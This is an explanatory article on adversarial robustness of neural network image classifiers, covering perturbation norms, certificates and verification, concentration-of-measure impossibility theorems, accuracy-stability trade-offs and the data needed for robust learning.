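# Can trained neural network classifiers be guaranteed accurate and stable?

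## What it means to guarantee that a classifier is accurate and stable

A classifier is a function that assigns each input, such as a photograph, one label from a fixed list. Most image classifiers today are neural networks, whose output depends on many adjustable weights. Training sets these weights so that the network correctly labels a collection of examples. A trained network may label nearly all new photographs correctly, yet assign a different label when someone alters a photograph too slightly for any viewer to notice. Since about 2013, researchers have asked whether any training method guarantees a classifier that is both accurate and stable under such changes, and what they can prove about a particular network after training.

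In a report on attacks against machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) says that designers can often prove a cryptographic algorithm secure under stated conditions, but that no comparable proofs exist for widely used learning algorithms. Developers adopt many defences because they appear to work.

### Classifiers, networks and training

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as ship and frog. Each image is 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image is a list of 3,072 numbers. Each number is stored in 8 bits, which allows 256 levels, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the values are 1/255 apart. A classifier for these images computes a score for each of the ten labels and outputs the label with the highest score. The margin is the difference between the highest score and the second highest.

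A ReLU network computes the scores in layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and adds a list of constants, and every layer except the last then replaces negative results by zero (the "rectified linear unit", or ReLU). With one hidden layer the formula is

F(x) = W₂ · max(0, W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

The graph of max(0, t) consists of two straight lines, so F is piecewise linear. The architecture, which the designer fixes before training, is the number of layers and the number of units in each. With 100 units in the hidden layer and ten labels, training sets 308,310 numbers.

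Developers usually set a network's weights by empirical risk minimisation, which means trying to make the average loss over all training images as small as possible. The loss measures how far the network's output on one image is from the right answer. Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues (2023), in *The Boundaries of Verifiable Accuracy, Robustness, and Generalisation in Deep Learning*, call such losses "local" because each term depends on a single data point. The average leaves out the network's outputs on the images surrounding a training image, so two networks with the same average loss can behave quite differently on those images. Training against worst-case perturbations changes the loss for this reason. Developers then measure accuracy as the share of correct labels on a test set of images kept out of training.

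### Measuring a small change

A perturbation δ is the list of 3,072 changes that someone adds to an image x. Two norms are common measures of its size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change in the list, regardless of sign. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank perturbations differently. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.7. Changing only one value, from 0 to 1, gives 1 in both norms, so this perturbation is larger than the first in ℓ∞ but smaller in ℓ2.

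A claim of stability therefore needs a threat model, which is the set of perturbations the claim covers. A common choice for small colour images is every perturbation with ℓ∞ norm at most 8/255. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the smallest such limits in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by noting that file formats with 8 bits per value discard differences below 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to them. Changes of 8/255 are larger than the format's precision but still hard to see. This threat model leaves out many other harmless changes. For example, shifting a picture sideways by one pixel can change many values by far more than 8/255, though a viewer still sees the same object. Zhao (2026) similarly notes in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on deep learning theory, that natural shifts in the data do not by themselves imply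 the threat model on which a robustness guarantee may depend.

### The discovery of adversarial examples

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) notes that researchers studied attacks on learned classifiers such as spam filters long before the present interest in neural networks. The systematic search for damaging perturbations began with *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013). The paper's attack starts from an input that the classifier handles correctly and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the classifier's score fastest, staying within a maximum distance of the original. On handwritten digits, it made a linear support vector machine (an older kind of classifier) mistake a "3" for a "7".

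Biggio and colleagues' main test concerned malicious PDF files, which the classifiers recognised by counting how often about 100 keywords appeared. Because an attacker can add keywords but cannot easily remove them without corrupting the file, the threat model allowed only additions. Adding five to ten keywords was enough to get past a linear support vector machine almost every time. The plain version of the attack was much less effective against neural networks, because their score was nearly flat around most malicious files and gave the search little slope to follow. When they added a term that pulled the search towards typical harmless files, the neural networks lost most of this protection. The perturbations in these experiments were limited in size, but they were visible in the altered digits.

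Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, independently found the same weakness in deep image classifiers, this time with barely visible changes, and named the altered images "adversarial examples". For a given image and a chosen wrong label, they looked for the perturbation with the smallest ℓ2 norm that made the network output that label while keeping every pixel value between 0 and 1. The exact minimum is hard to compute, so they approximated it, which worked on every image they tried. For AlexNet, a network trained on the large ImageNet collection, the root-mean-square change in pixel value averaged 0.0065 over 64 images, less than two grey levels out of 255.

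The experiments on handwritten digits also show that these perturbations cause far more errors than larger random noise. Two small networks had test errors of 1.64% and 1.54% and made no errors on their training images. Perturbations with average distortions of 0.058 and 0.065 reduced their accuracy on those training images to 0%. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a larger distortion than either, caused no errors in either network.

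The perturbations also did not depend entirely on the details of one training run. Szegedy and colleagues split the training images into two halves and trained a network on each. Perturbations computed for one network produced an error rate of 5.9% in the other, compared with 2.4% for random noise of about the same size. Enlarging both to a distortion of 0.1 raised the error rates to 43% and 2.7%. The researchers suspected that adversarial examples occupy regions of extremely low probability that lie close to virtually every image, but acknowledged that they had no deep understanding of how often such examples appear.

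### Worst-case and random changes in a linear classifier

A year later Goodfellow and colleagues argued that the explanation could be much simpler, because a linear function in many dimensions is enough. Consider a classifier with two labels, ship and frog, and a single score

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₃₀₇₂x₃₀₇₂,

which outputs "ship" when the score is positive and "frog" otherwise. Let every weight be +1 or −1. An attacker who may change each value by at most 8/255 can lower every value that has weight +1 and raise every value that has weight −1. Each of these changes takes 8/255 off the score and they all add up, to 3,072 × 8/255, or about 96. (Values already close to 0 or 1 leave a little less room than this.)

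If a coin toss sets the direction of each change instead, the perturbation has the same size as before in both norms, but its contributions to the score mostly cancel. Their sum has mean zero and a standard deviation of √3,072 × 8/255, or about 1.7.

If half the weights are positive and the pixel values are spread evenly and independently between 0 and 1, scores vary from image to image with a standard deviation of 16. An image with a score of 20 looks securely classified. Perturbations with random signs would flip it only if they changed the score by more than eleven times the standard deviation of such changes. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent terms, puts the chance of that below one in 10²⁸, so a tester could try random perturbations for a lifetime without finding a failure. But changing each value by two grey levels in the worst direction is enough to flip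 the classification, since 3,072 × 2/255 is about 24, which exceeds the score of 20.

With d inputs and weights of average magnitude m, the worst perturbation under an ℓ∞ limit ε changes the score by ε·m·d, as Goodfellow and colleagues point out. This change grows in proportion to the number of inputs, while the typical effect of random signs grows only with the square root of that number. A similar gap appears in the ℓ2 norm. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves that, for linear classifiers with any number of labels, a random perturbation must be about √d times as long as the worst one to change the label. If an attacker is restricted to a random subspace of dimension k, the perturbation must be about √(d/k) times as long. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation about 10 times as long as the worst one, which may still be too small to notice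 in a complicated image.

An experiment on real data agrees with this arithmetic. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. Shifting every pixel by 0.25 against the sign of its weight raised the error rate to 99%. That shift is large, a quarter of the full pixel range, but the images are almost purely black and white, and people can still read the altered digits easily.

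A ReLU network is only piecewise linear, so the argument does not automatically carry over to it. Goodfellow and his co-authors hypothesized that such networks behave almost linearly because their designers chose units that make training easy. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (2021) proves that, in networks with random weights and a constant number of layers, the function is close enough to linear over a fairly large ball around a typical input for adversarial examples to exist. Training makes weights far from random, so this proof does not cover trained networks, for which the linear explanation rests on good experimental support.

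### Stability, verification and certificates

A classifier f is stable, or robust, at an input x with radius ε if f(x + δ) = f(x) for every perturbation δ of norm at most ε. This is a stronger requirement than stability under random noise, which allows rare exceptions. The linear classifier above is stable at x under the 8/255 threat model only if its score is more than 96 away from zero, so it is not stable at the image with a score of 20, even if random changes almost never alter the predicted class.

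Stability alone does not make a classifier useful. Bastounis and colleagues describe a classifier that returns "ship" for all images as "perfectly robust yet useless". Any classifier that changes its answer must have a boundary between labels, and it cannot be stable at inputs on or very near that boundary. A sensible guarantee therefore has to concern the inputs that the task produces, and it has to require both correctness and stability. Robust accuracy meets both requirements because it is the share of those inputs that the classifier labels correctly and at which it is also stable. With a stability radius of zero, this is ordinary accuracy. If ship is one of ten equally common classes, the classifier that always answers "ship" has a robust accuracy of 10% at any radius.

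Establishing stability requires reasoning about infinitely many perturbed images at once. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, distinguish two ways of posing the problem. In verification, a program called a verifier takes a classifier, an input and a radius, and tries to prove that the classifier is stable within that radius. A complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample, whereas an incomplete one may return "unknown". In certification, a program takes a classifier and an input and returns a radius, called the certificate, within which the label provably does not change. A complete verifier can also produce certificates by repeatedly halving the interval of possible radii. Other methods compute the certificate from the margin and a bound on how fast the scores can change.

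For the linear classifier, dividing the score by the sum of the absolute weights gives the exact ℓ∞ radius, which here is 20/3,072, or about 0.0065 (1.7 grey levels). The certificate is easy to compute, but the radius is too small to be of much use. Conversely, Brau and colleagues observe that a network may be hard to fool even when there is no practical way to prove it.

A certificate also doesn't show that the label is right. If a network labels a photograph of a ship "frog" and has a certificate at radius 8/255, it provably labels every image within that radius "frog" too. Correctness can be checked only on inputs whose true labels people have supplied, such as those in a test set. Certified robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and for which a proof of stability exists at the chosen radius. Suppose a network labels 9,400 of 10,000 test images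 correctly, and a verifier proves stability for 5,000 of these, finds counterexamples for 3,500 and reaches no result for 900. The certified robust accuracy is 50%. The robust accuracy on this test set is between 50% and 59%, depending on how many of the 900 undecided images are stable.

### Four guarantees

The word "guarantee" covers four claims of increasing reach.

A certificate provides a guarantee for one input, such as a photograph. It needs no assumption about where the photograph came from, but it guarantees only stability, because nobody has checked the label of a new photograph. Complete verification of ReLU networks is NP-complete, as Brau and colleagues recount, which means that no known method is fast on all cases. This limits which networks anyone can check in practice, but it does not affect the validity of a proof once found.

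A guarantee for a test set gives a certified robust accuracy, which is the share of its 10,000 labelled images for which the classifier is proven to be correct and stable. The guarantee covers only those images.

A guarantee for future inputs from the same source requires statistics as well as proof. If the test images are independent draws from the source and were not used to train or choose the network, Hoeffding's inequality implies, with 99% confidence, that the robust accuracy on the source is at most 1.5 percentage points below the certified figure on 10,000 images. This holds for any source distribution. It limits the share of failures but cannot rule them out. If one input in 10,000 is unstable, there is about a 37% chance that a test set of 10,000 contains no unstable inputs. Bastounis and colleagues construct sources for which a network can be stable on all its training and test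 data and still, with some small probability, be unstable on the next input. They conclude that a certificate on the available data gives no assurance for future samples. Their theorem rules out certainty about every future input, but the statistical bound on the share of failures still holds. Neither result applies once the source changes, such as when a hospital replaces its scanner.

The broadest guarantee is one for a training procedure. It would state that for every task in some family, the procedure will with high probability turn a large enough sample into a classifier with high robust accuracy. No such guarantee can cover all tasks, because the classical No-Free-Lunch theorem shows that every learning algorithm fails on some task, even without perturbations. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić, 2021) proves a more specific result. For any fixed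 ReLU architecture, there are tasks on which every network of that architecture is either inaccurate or unstable on part of the data, although a network of another size is both accurate and stable on the same task.

Impossibility theorems differ in which of these guarantees they rule out, and ruling out one need not rule out the others. The theorem on fixed architectures rules out a guarantee for a training procedure over a family of tasks that includes those constructed for the theorem. It does not invalidate a certificate for a particular network on a particular photograph, or a certified robust accuracy on a test set. A theorem showing that the task itself is impossible has wider consequences. If no classifier is both accurate and stable on inputs from a given source, then no network can have high robust accuracy on future inputs from that source, and every training procedure fails there,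 however much data and computation it uses.

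## Whether an accurate and stable classifier exists for the task

Whether a classifier can be both accurate and stable depends first on the task's inputs, their labels and the threat model. Suppose a photograph of a ship and one of a frog are at most 2ε apart. The image halfway between them is then within ε of both. No classifier can be correct and stable at both photographs, because it would have to label the halfway image both "ship" and "frog".

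Such pairs lower the best possible robust accuracy only slightly if they are rare. Suppose a task has equally many ships and frogs, and a fraction q of the ships can be paired one-to-one with frogs at most 2ε away. Every classifier fails on at least one image in each pair, so its robust accuracy is at most 1 − q/2.

### Classes that lie far apart

Distance between the classes is also sufficient, as Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, prove. If inputs with different labels are always at least 2r apart, some classifier is correct and stable at every input for every radius below r. Their classifier measures how far an image is from each class, meaning from the nearest image that the task could produce with that label, and outputs the label of the nearest class. A ship that moves by less than r is still less than r from the class of ships. It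 started at least 2r from every frog, so it is still more than r from all of them, and the label stays "ship". (At exactly r it could be halfway to a frog, where the distances tie.)

The scores of this classifier change slowly as the image changes. A function's Lipschitz constant is the largest factor by which it can magnify a change in its input. Changing an image by some amount changes its distance to each class by at most that amount, so these distances have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

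Yang and colleagues then measured the ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographed house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet classes. The table gives the smallest distance they found in each dataset, with pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Dataset | Smallest distance between two training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image | Usual radius ε |
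|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.005 |

With a few exceptions, images with different labels are more than 2ε apart in every dataset, where ε is the perturbation radius. For CIFAR-10, half the smallest distance between such training images is about 27/255, more than three times the usual radius of 8/255. The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 training images, including a duplicate with conflicting labels. In Restricted ImageNet, three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images are also exceptions. Yang and colleagues cite earlier work that computed the lowest possible robust error on standard datasets and found that it was zero at typical radii.

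These distances are between images in finite collections, while the theorem requires the distance between all images the task could produce. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that close pairs, if they exist, are too rare to appear in the test sets. They also built proof-of-concept networks that are accurate and robust on some of the datasets.

The theorem does not provide a way to learn the classifier, because nobody has the complete set of possible ships. The obvious substitute is a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training image. If the closest training image with the right label is at distance s from a new image, the triangle inequality guarantees a correct and stable answer only for radii below r − s/2. On CIFAR-10, this guarantee requires a training image of the same class whose pixel values are all within about 0.21 of the new image's,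 and photographs of two different ships are seldom that close.

### The argument that adversarial examples are inevitable

Several theorems published from 2018 onwards suggest that stability may be impossible in high dimensions. They rest on concentration of measure, the fact that for many high-dimensional distributions, any region with a modest share of the probability lies close to almost every other point.

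The standard normal distribution gives the simplest case. Let each input be a list of 3,072 independent standard normal numbers, and let a classifier be wrong on a region E that has probability 1%. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, among all regions of a given probability, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) has the fewest inputs within a given distance t. For every region E, therefore,

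P(an input lies within t of E) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(P(E)) + t),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, at least half of all inputs lie within 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. A typical input has length √3,072, or about 55, so these perturbations are only about 4% and 8% as long as the input.

The distances 2.33 and 4.65 are the same in any number of dimensions, but the length of a typical input grows with the dimension, so the perturbations become small relative to the input. Even reducing the error rate from 1% to one in a million can at most roughly double the distance that covers half of all inputs, from 2.33 to 4.75.

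*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) applies the inequality to noisy copies of an image. The noise is Gaussian regardless of how the photographs are distributed. If noise with standard deviation σ causes errors in 1% of the copies, at least half of the copies are within 2.33σ of an error. Modeling the error region as a half-space gives only an estimate of the distance from the clean image to an error. In two examples, this estimate was 0.081 and 0.246, and the researchers found errors at 0.159 and 0.189.

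Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, studied a task with a known perfect solution. The inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and each input is labelled by its sphere. They trained a ReLU network on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. When they searched along the inner sphere, they still found errors, at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points. By comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

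Their theorem explains why such errors are close. If a classifier is wrong on a fraction μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, wherever the errors are. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, this expression is about 0.10. Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three kinds on different amounts of data and found that the networks' errors were almost as far away as the theorem allows, so on this task the networks were about as stable as they could be at their error rates.

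But the conclusion doesn't apply to a classifier that makes no errors. One of the three kinds of network squares the outputs of its hidden units, so its boundary between the labels is an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned an ellipsoid that lies entirely between the spheres, which left no adversarial examples on them. When it was trained on a million points instead, most of the ellipsoid's 500 axes had the wrong length, even though random testing found no errors.

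*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another solution that needs only a modest amount of data. In high dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about √2 apart, while points on the outer sphere are farther apart. Linking all points that are up to slightly more than √2 apart therefore joins the inner points into one densely connected group and leaves the outer points isolated. A classifier based on these links makes almost no errors, even on perturbed inputs.

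### A theorem for every classifier

Another kind of theorem applies even to classifiers that make no errors. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) distinguishes these theorems by their definition of an adversarial example. Gilmer and colleagues define it as a nearby input that the classifier gets wrong. In these theorems, it is any nearby input that the classifier labels differently from the original, even if the new label is correct.

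Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove such a result for images with n pixel values between 0 and 1, which together form an n-dimensional cube. They assume that each class c has a probability density that never exceeds some finite number U_c. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U_c = 1, and a class confined to a hundredth of its volume has U_c of at least 100. The classifier may be any function that gives every image in the cube one label, provided that the region for each label has a well-defined volume. Choose a class c whose label covers at most half of the cube, and draw an image x from that class. For any ε > 0, with probability at least

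1 − U_c · (1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε)),

the classifier either mislabels x or gives a different label to some image in the cube within ℓ2 distance ε of x. (The paper contains a slightly stronger version for labels that cover much less than half of the cube.)

The result follows from the Gaussian case. Applying Φ to each entry of a standard normal vector gives a point distributed uniformly over the cube. The slope of Φ is at most 1/√(2π), or about 0.4, so Φ shortens all distances by a factor of at least 2.5. The images that do not receive label c fill at least half of the cube. By the Gaussian inequality, the images more than ε away from them fill at most a share 1 − Φ(√(2π) · ε) of the cube. The probability that an image from class c is one of these is at most U_c times this share.

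Suppose two classes each fill half of the cube evenly, so that U_c = 2. For ε = 1, the theorem implies that at least 98.8% of one class is either mislabelled or within distance 1 of a different label. That distance is small, since a random point in a cube with 3,072 dimensions has length about 32. A related theorem in the same paper limits how many values an attacker can change, but not the size of each change. In this example, 99% of the class is either mislabelled or can be given a different label by changing 136 of the 3,072 values.

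The result is much weaker for the ℓ∞ norm. With ε = 8/255 and the same two classes, the formula guarantees a failure for only about 6% of images, and it guarantees nothing once U_c exceeds 2.2. Shafahi and colleagues point out that some regions nearly attain the ℓ∞ bound, so a better proof could not improve it much.

This theorem is consistent with the one about separated classes, because no task can meaningfully satisfy the conditions of both. If ships and frogs fill the cube as in the example, most images in at least one class lie close to the other class, so the classes are not separated.

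Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, make an assumption about how images arise instead. They suppose that a generator, a function like those in image-producing networks, turns d independent standard normal numbers into an image. If moving these numbers by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, and no label covers more than half of the images, then at least

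1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²))

of the images lie within η of another generated image with a different label. For η = 2L this is 83%. If the images are scaled to a typical length of √d and L = 1, the perturbation has length 2, compared with about 55 for d = 3,072. For a generator that starts from only 100 numbers, a typical image has length 10, and a perturbation a fifth as long is no longer so small.

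Fawzi and colleagues point out that the theorem covers every classifier, including a person who sorts images into the same classes. So either people would also change their answers after small perturbations, or no smooth generator with many inputs produces natural images. If people are stable, that is evidence against the theorem's assumption that such a generator exists.

### Whether images satisfy the assumptions

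The bound on density is a strong assumption in high dimensions. If every pixel value of every ship image lies between 0 and 0.998, the whole class fits into a smaller cube with volume 0.998³⁰⁷², about 1/470 of the original. U_c is then at least 470, and for ε = 1 the theorem no longer guarantees anything. Even for ε = 10, nearly a third of the length of a random image, the theorem guarantees nothing if the pixel values lie between 0 and 0.9.

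A class that the theorem does not cover can still be vulnerable to small perturbations. If the frog images fill part of the same smaller cube, the theorem applies again inside it, with slightly shorter distances. Under the ℓ2 norm, a stable classifier needs classes that occupy little volume and lie apart from each other.

Shafahi and colleagues discuss the possibility that images lie on surfaces with no volume, which would make U_c infinite. They suggest adding a little random noise to the images, which thickens the surface, and applying the theorem to the noisy images. This makes U_c finite, but it is still enormous when the layer is thin, so the theorem remains weak unless ε is large.

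They also show that the number of pixels does not by itself determine how stable a classifier can be. Replacing each pixel of a 28 × 28 MNIST image with a 2 × 2 block of identical pixels quadruples the number of dimensions and doubles all ℓ2 distances. The best possible classifier then tolerates perturbations exactly twice as large, but the ℓ2 norms of the images also double, so its stability relative to image size is unchanged. An ordinarily trained network nevertheless became easier to fool on the enlarged images, which must be a weakness of the training.

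Shafahi and colleagues also compared 56 × 56 MNIST images, which have 3,136 dimensions, with CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072. Both tasks have ten classes, but the CIFAR-10 networks were far easier to fool, with or without training against perturbations. The researchers attribute part of the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10 images, which spreads each class over more of the cube. The experiment supports this explanation only indirectly, because it tests particular networks and nobody knows the true density of the classes in either dataset.

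*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) provides a more direct check, using the distances in the data. It builds on a 2019 result by Mahloujifar and colleagues. For an error rate α, the method searches among regions that contain at least a share α of the inputs for the one with the fewest inputs within ε of it. The share of inputs farther than ε from that region is an upper limit on the robust accuracy of any classifier with that error rate. If even one region of the required size is far from most of the data, concentration alone cannot explain why networks fail.

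Gilmer and colleagues found such a region for MNIST. They took a half-space in the direction along which the digits vary most, and placed its boundary so that it contained 1% of the images. The average ℓ2 distance from an image to this region was 6.59. For a standard network with an error rate of 0.7%, the average distance from an image to an error was only 1.3. The geometry of the digits would allow errors to be about five times as far away at a similar error rate. In a direction along which the digits hardly vary, a half-space containing only 0.01% of the images was at an average distance of 0.084. When data are normally distributed with equal variance in every direction, changing the direction of the half-space brings no such gain.

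Zhao similarly concludes that the sphere theorem is a warning about geometry but probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. The MNIST measurement supports this view for digits, but its distances come from one simple dataset, so it does not rule out a real limit for more varied photographs.

### A trade-off between accuracy and stability

Even when a stable classifier exists, it may be less accurate than the best unstable one. Yang and colleagues discuss an example by Tsipras and co-authors in which this trade-off is unavoidable. The following version has 3,072 features and a label y that is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature equals y in 95% of cases and −y otherwise. Given y, the remaining 3,071 features are independent and normally distributed with mean 0.05y and standard deviation 1, so each is only weakly correlated with the label.

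Averaging the weak features predicts the label with 99.7% accuracy because their noise largely cancels. An attacker who can change every feature by at most 0.1 can shift each weak feature by 0.1 against the label, which changes its mean from 0.05y to −0.05y and reduces the accuracy of the average to 0.3%. A classifier that uses only the first feature remains 95% accurate under this attack because a change of 0.1 cannot turn +1 into −1.

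No other combination of the features avoids the problem. After the attack, an input whose first feature is right looks the same as an ordinary input of the opposite class whose first feature is wrong. Ordinary inputs with a wrong first feature make up 5% of the data. A classifier with an overall error rate of 1% can be wrong on at most a fifth of them, so the attack makes it misclassify at least four-fifths of the inputs whose first feature is right. Its robust accuracy is therefore at most 0.95 × 0.2, or 19%. More generally, robust accuracy in this example cannot exceed 19 times the ordinary error rate.

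The trade-off disappears if the first feature is always right, because it alone then gives 100% accuracy at any radius below 1. The trade-off also shrinks for weaker attacks. Yang and colleagues note that the theorem applies only if ε is at least twice the mean of the weak features, which is 0.1 here. If the attacker can change each feature by only 0.01, averaging the weak features is still 98.7% accurate.

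A finite sample can look very well separated even when no classifier is both 99% accurate and stable, because random samples in many dimensions are almost never close to each other. Among 50,000 samples from the toy distribution above, the two closest with different labels are typically about 3.8 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, which is nearly forty times the attack radius. For CIFAR-10, the closest such pair is only about seven times the attack radius apart. It is therefore unsafe to infer from the distances between image classes, as Yang and colleagues do, that the trade-off in image classification is not intrinsic.

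Human labelling provides better evidence for photographs. If people give the same answer after every change of up to 8/255, their labelling is itself an accurate and stable classifier at that radius. This argument works only for images on which people agree.

### Ambiguous labels

Two people may reasonably disagree about whether a blurred photograph shows a cat or a dog. The lowest error rate any classifier can achieve on such a task is called the Bayes error. Suppose two people label each image independently and disagree on 4% of the images. Whenever they disagree, a classifier's single answer differs from at least one of their labels, so its error rate, averaged over the two sets of labels, is at least 2%. This limit applies even without perturbations, and robust accuracy cannot exceed ordinary accuracy.

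Perturbations can lower the limit much further. For example, inputs might lie along a line divided into many narrow stripes, with labels that are 60% "cat" and 40% "dog" in every other stripe and the reverse in the rest. The most accurate classifier changes its answer at every boundary and is right 60% of the time. If the perturbation radius exceeds the width of a stripe, this classifier is stable nowhere, so its robust accuracy is zero. Always answering "cat" gives a robust accuracy of 50%, and no classifier can do noticeably better.

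*Deterministic Bounds on Accuracy and Stability of Metric-Space Regression and Classification* (Gottschling, Gawlikowski and Caprio, 2026) expresses the conflict as a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Suppose two inputs are less than τ apart, their target outputs are a distance D apart, and a model is within η of the target at both inputs. The model's local Lipschitz constant near the first input must then be at least (D − 2η)/τ. For targets 1 apart, inputs 0.01 apart and errors of 0.1, this is at least 80. For a classifier that outputs only labels, the bound adds little to the argument about the halfway image, but it also covers models with numerical outputs.

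They also estimate how much ambiguity a dataset contains. Their algorithm takes an image and collects the labels of other images within a chosen distance. They assume that each label could also be right for the first image. The algorithm then builds a new dataset in which the first image appears once with each collected label. If K is the average disagreement within these groups, the best possible accuracy on the new dataset is between 1 − K and 1 − K/2. For one image with three labels "cat" and one "dog", three of the six pairs disagree, so K is 0.5 and the limits are 50% and 75%. Always answering "cat" achieves the upper limit.

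For test images, this method gives 100% for MNIST, 96.9% to 98.4% for EuroSAT satellite images, and 83.8% to 91.9% for CIFAR-10. These figures are limits on accuracy for the constructed datasets, which differ from the original test sets. One network correctly labelled 91.2% of the original CIFAR-10 test images but only 79.3% of the constructed version. An ordinarily trained network in the experiments of Yang and colleagues reached 93.8% on the original images, which is above the CIFAR-10 range.

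Gottschling and colleagues stress that their bounds depend on the metric and noise thresholds as well as the dataset. For images they used a distance based on wavelets, which describe an image by its patterns at different scales. This distance may not match what people see as similar. A poor choice can group unrelated images together or miss real ambiguity. CIFAR-10 came without a noise model, so they set the threshold by a rule of thumb based on the distances in the data. Under the ℓ∞ norm, Yang and colleagues found no two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels closer than 0.212, so at a threshold of 8/255 (about 0.031) Gottschling and colleagues' method would find no ambiguity among them.

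## How much data, computation and network size stability requires

A task can have an accurate and stable classifier that training can't find. The training sample may be too small to identify it, or the chosen network too small to represent it. Even with enough data and a large enough network, finding the right weights may take too long.

### Examples needed

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a task with two labels, +1 and −1, and d features. Inputs labelled +1 are normally distributed around an unknown vector θ of length √d, and inputs labelled −1 around −θ, with standard deviation σ in every feature. A simple learner multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results to get an estimate w of θ, and labels a new input x by the sign of w·x.

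Suppose d is 3,072, every entry of θ is +1 or −1, and σ is 4. A single training example then gives an accuracy of about 99.9%. Each entry of w is mostly noise, but the noise in w·x largely cancels across the features, while the small contributions of θ add up. When an attacker may change each feature by 0.5, the noise in the weights does not cancel, because the attacker's changes add up as they did for the linear ship-and-frog classifier. Robust accuracy is only about 2% with one training example, but rises to about 74% when four are averaged and about 99% when eight are.

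The gap between the data needed for accuracy and for stability widens with the dimension d. One example is enough for 99% accuracy if σ is at most a constant times d^(1/4). Stability requires a reasonably accurate estimate of the individual entries of θ, which takes on the order of σ² examples, or order √d at the largest permitted σ. Schmidt and colleagues prove that about ε²√d examples suffice for 99% robust accuracy under an ℓ∞ limit ε, for ε between d^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. They also show that with fewer than about ε²√d/log d examples, every learner has an expected robust error of almost 50%, which is no better than always giving the same answer.

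The proof of the lower bound treats θ as a random draw from a standard normal distribution. From the sample, a learner can infer at most that new inputs labelled +1 are normally distributed around some vector z, and those labelled −1 around −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from every input labelled +1 and add it to every input labelled −1. Both groups are then centred on zero, and no classifier can tell them apart. With few examples z is small, because the sample contains little information about any single entry of θ. The attacker does not need to know the classifier. But the theorem describes how the required number of examples grows with the dimension, and for the example with 3,072 features its formula does not rule out that a better learner needs only one example.

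The gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second task by Schmidt and colleagues, every feature is +1 or −1 and matches its class's pattern slightly more than half the time. Linear classifiers again need many more examples for stability than for accuracy. But rounding each feature to +1 or −1 undoes every change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first reaches 99% robust accuracy after one example. On the nearly black-and-white MNIST digits, a similar first layer greatly reduced the number of images networks needed. On CIFAR-10, it made no significant difference.

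### Learning within a fixed class

These results assume a particular form of data. Learning theory also studies guarantees that hold for every data source, given only the class of classifiers, such as all networks of one architecture. With two labels, the key quantity is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. A class shatters k inputs if, for each of the 2ᵏ ways to label them, it contains a classifier that produces those labels. The VC dimension is the largest k for which the class shatters some set of k inputs. Straight lines in a plane shatter the three corners of a triangle but no set of four points, so their VC dimension is 3.

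Without perturbations, a class can be learned from a number of examples that does not depend on the source if and only if its VC dimension is finite. In that case, picking the member of the class with the fewest errors on the training data is enough. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019) prove in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* that this method can fail when the classifier must also be stable. A learner is called proper if it always outputs a member of the class. They construct a class with a VC dimension of at most 1 for which every proper learner, given any number of examples, fails on some source, even though the class contains a perfectly robust classifier for that source.

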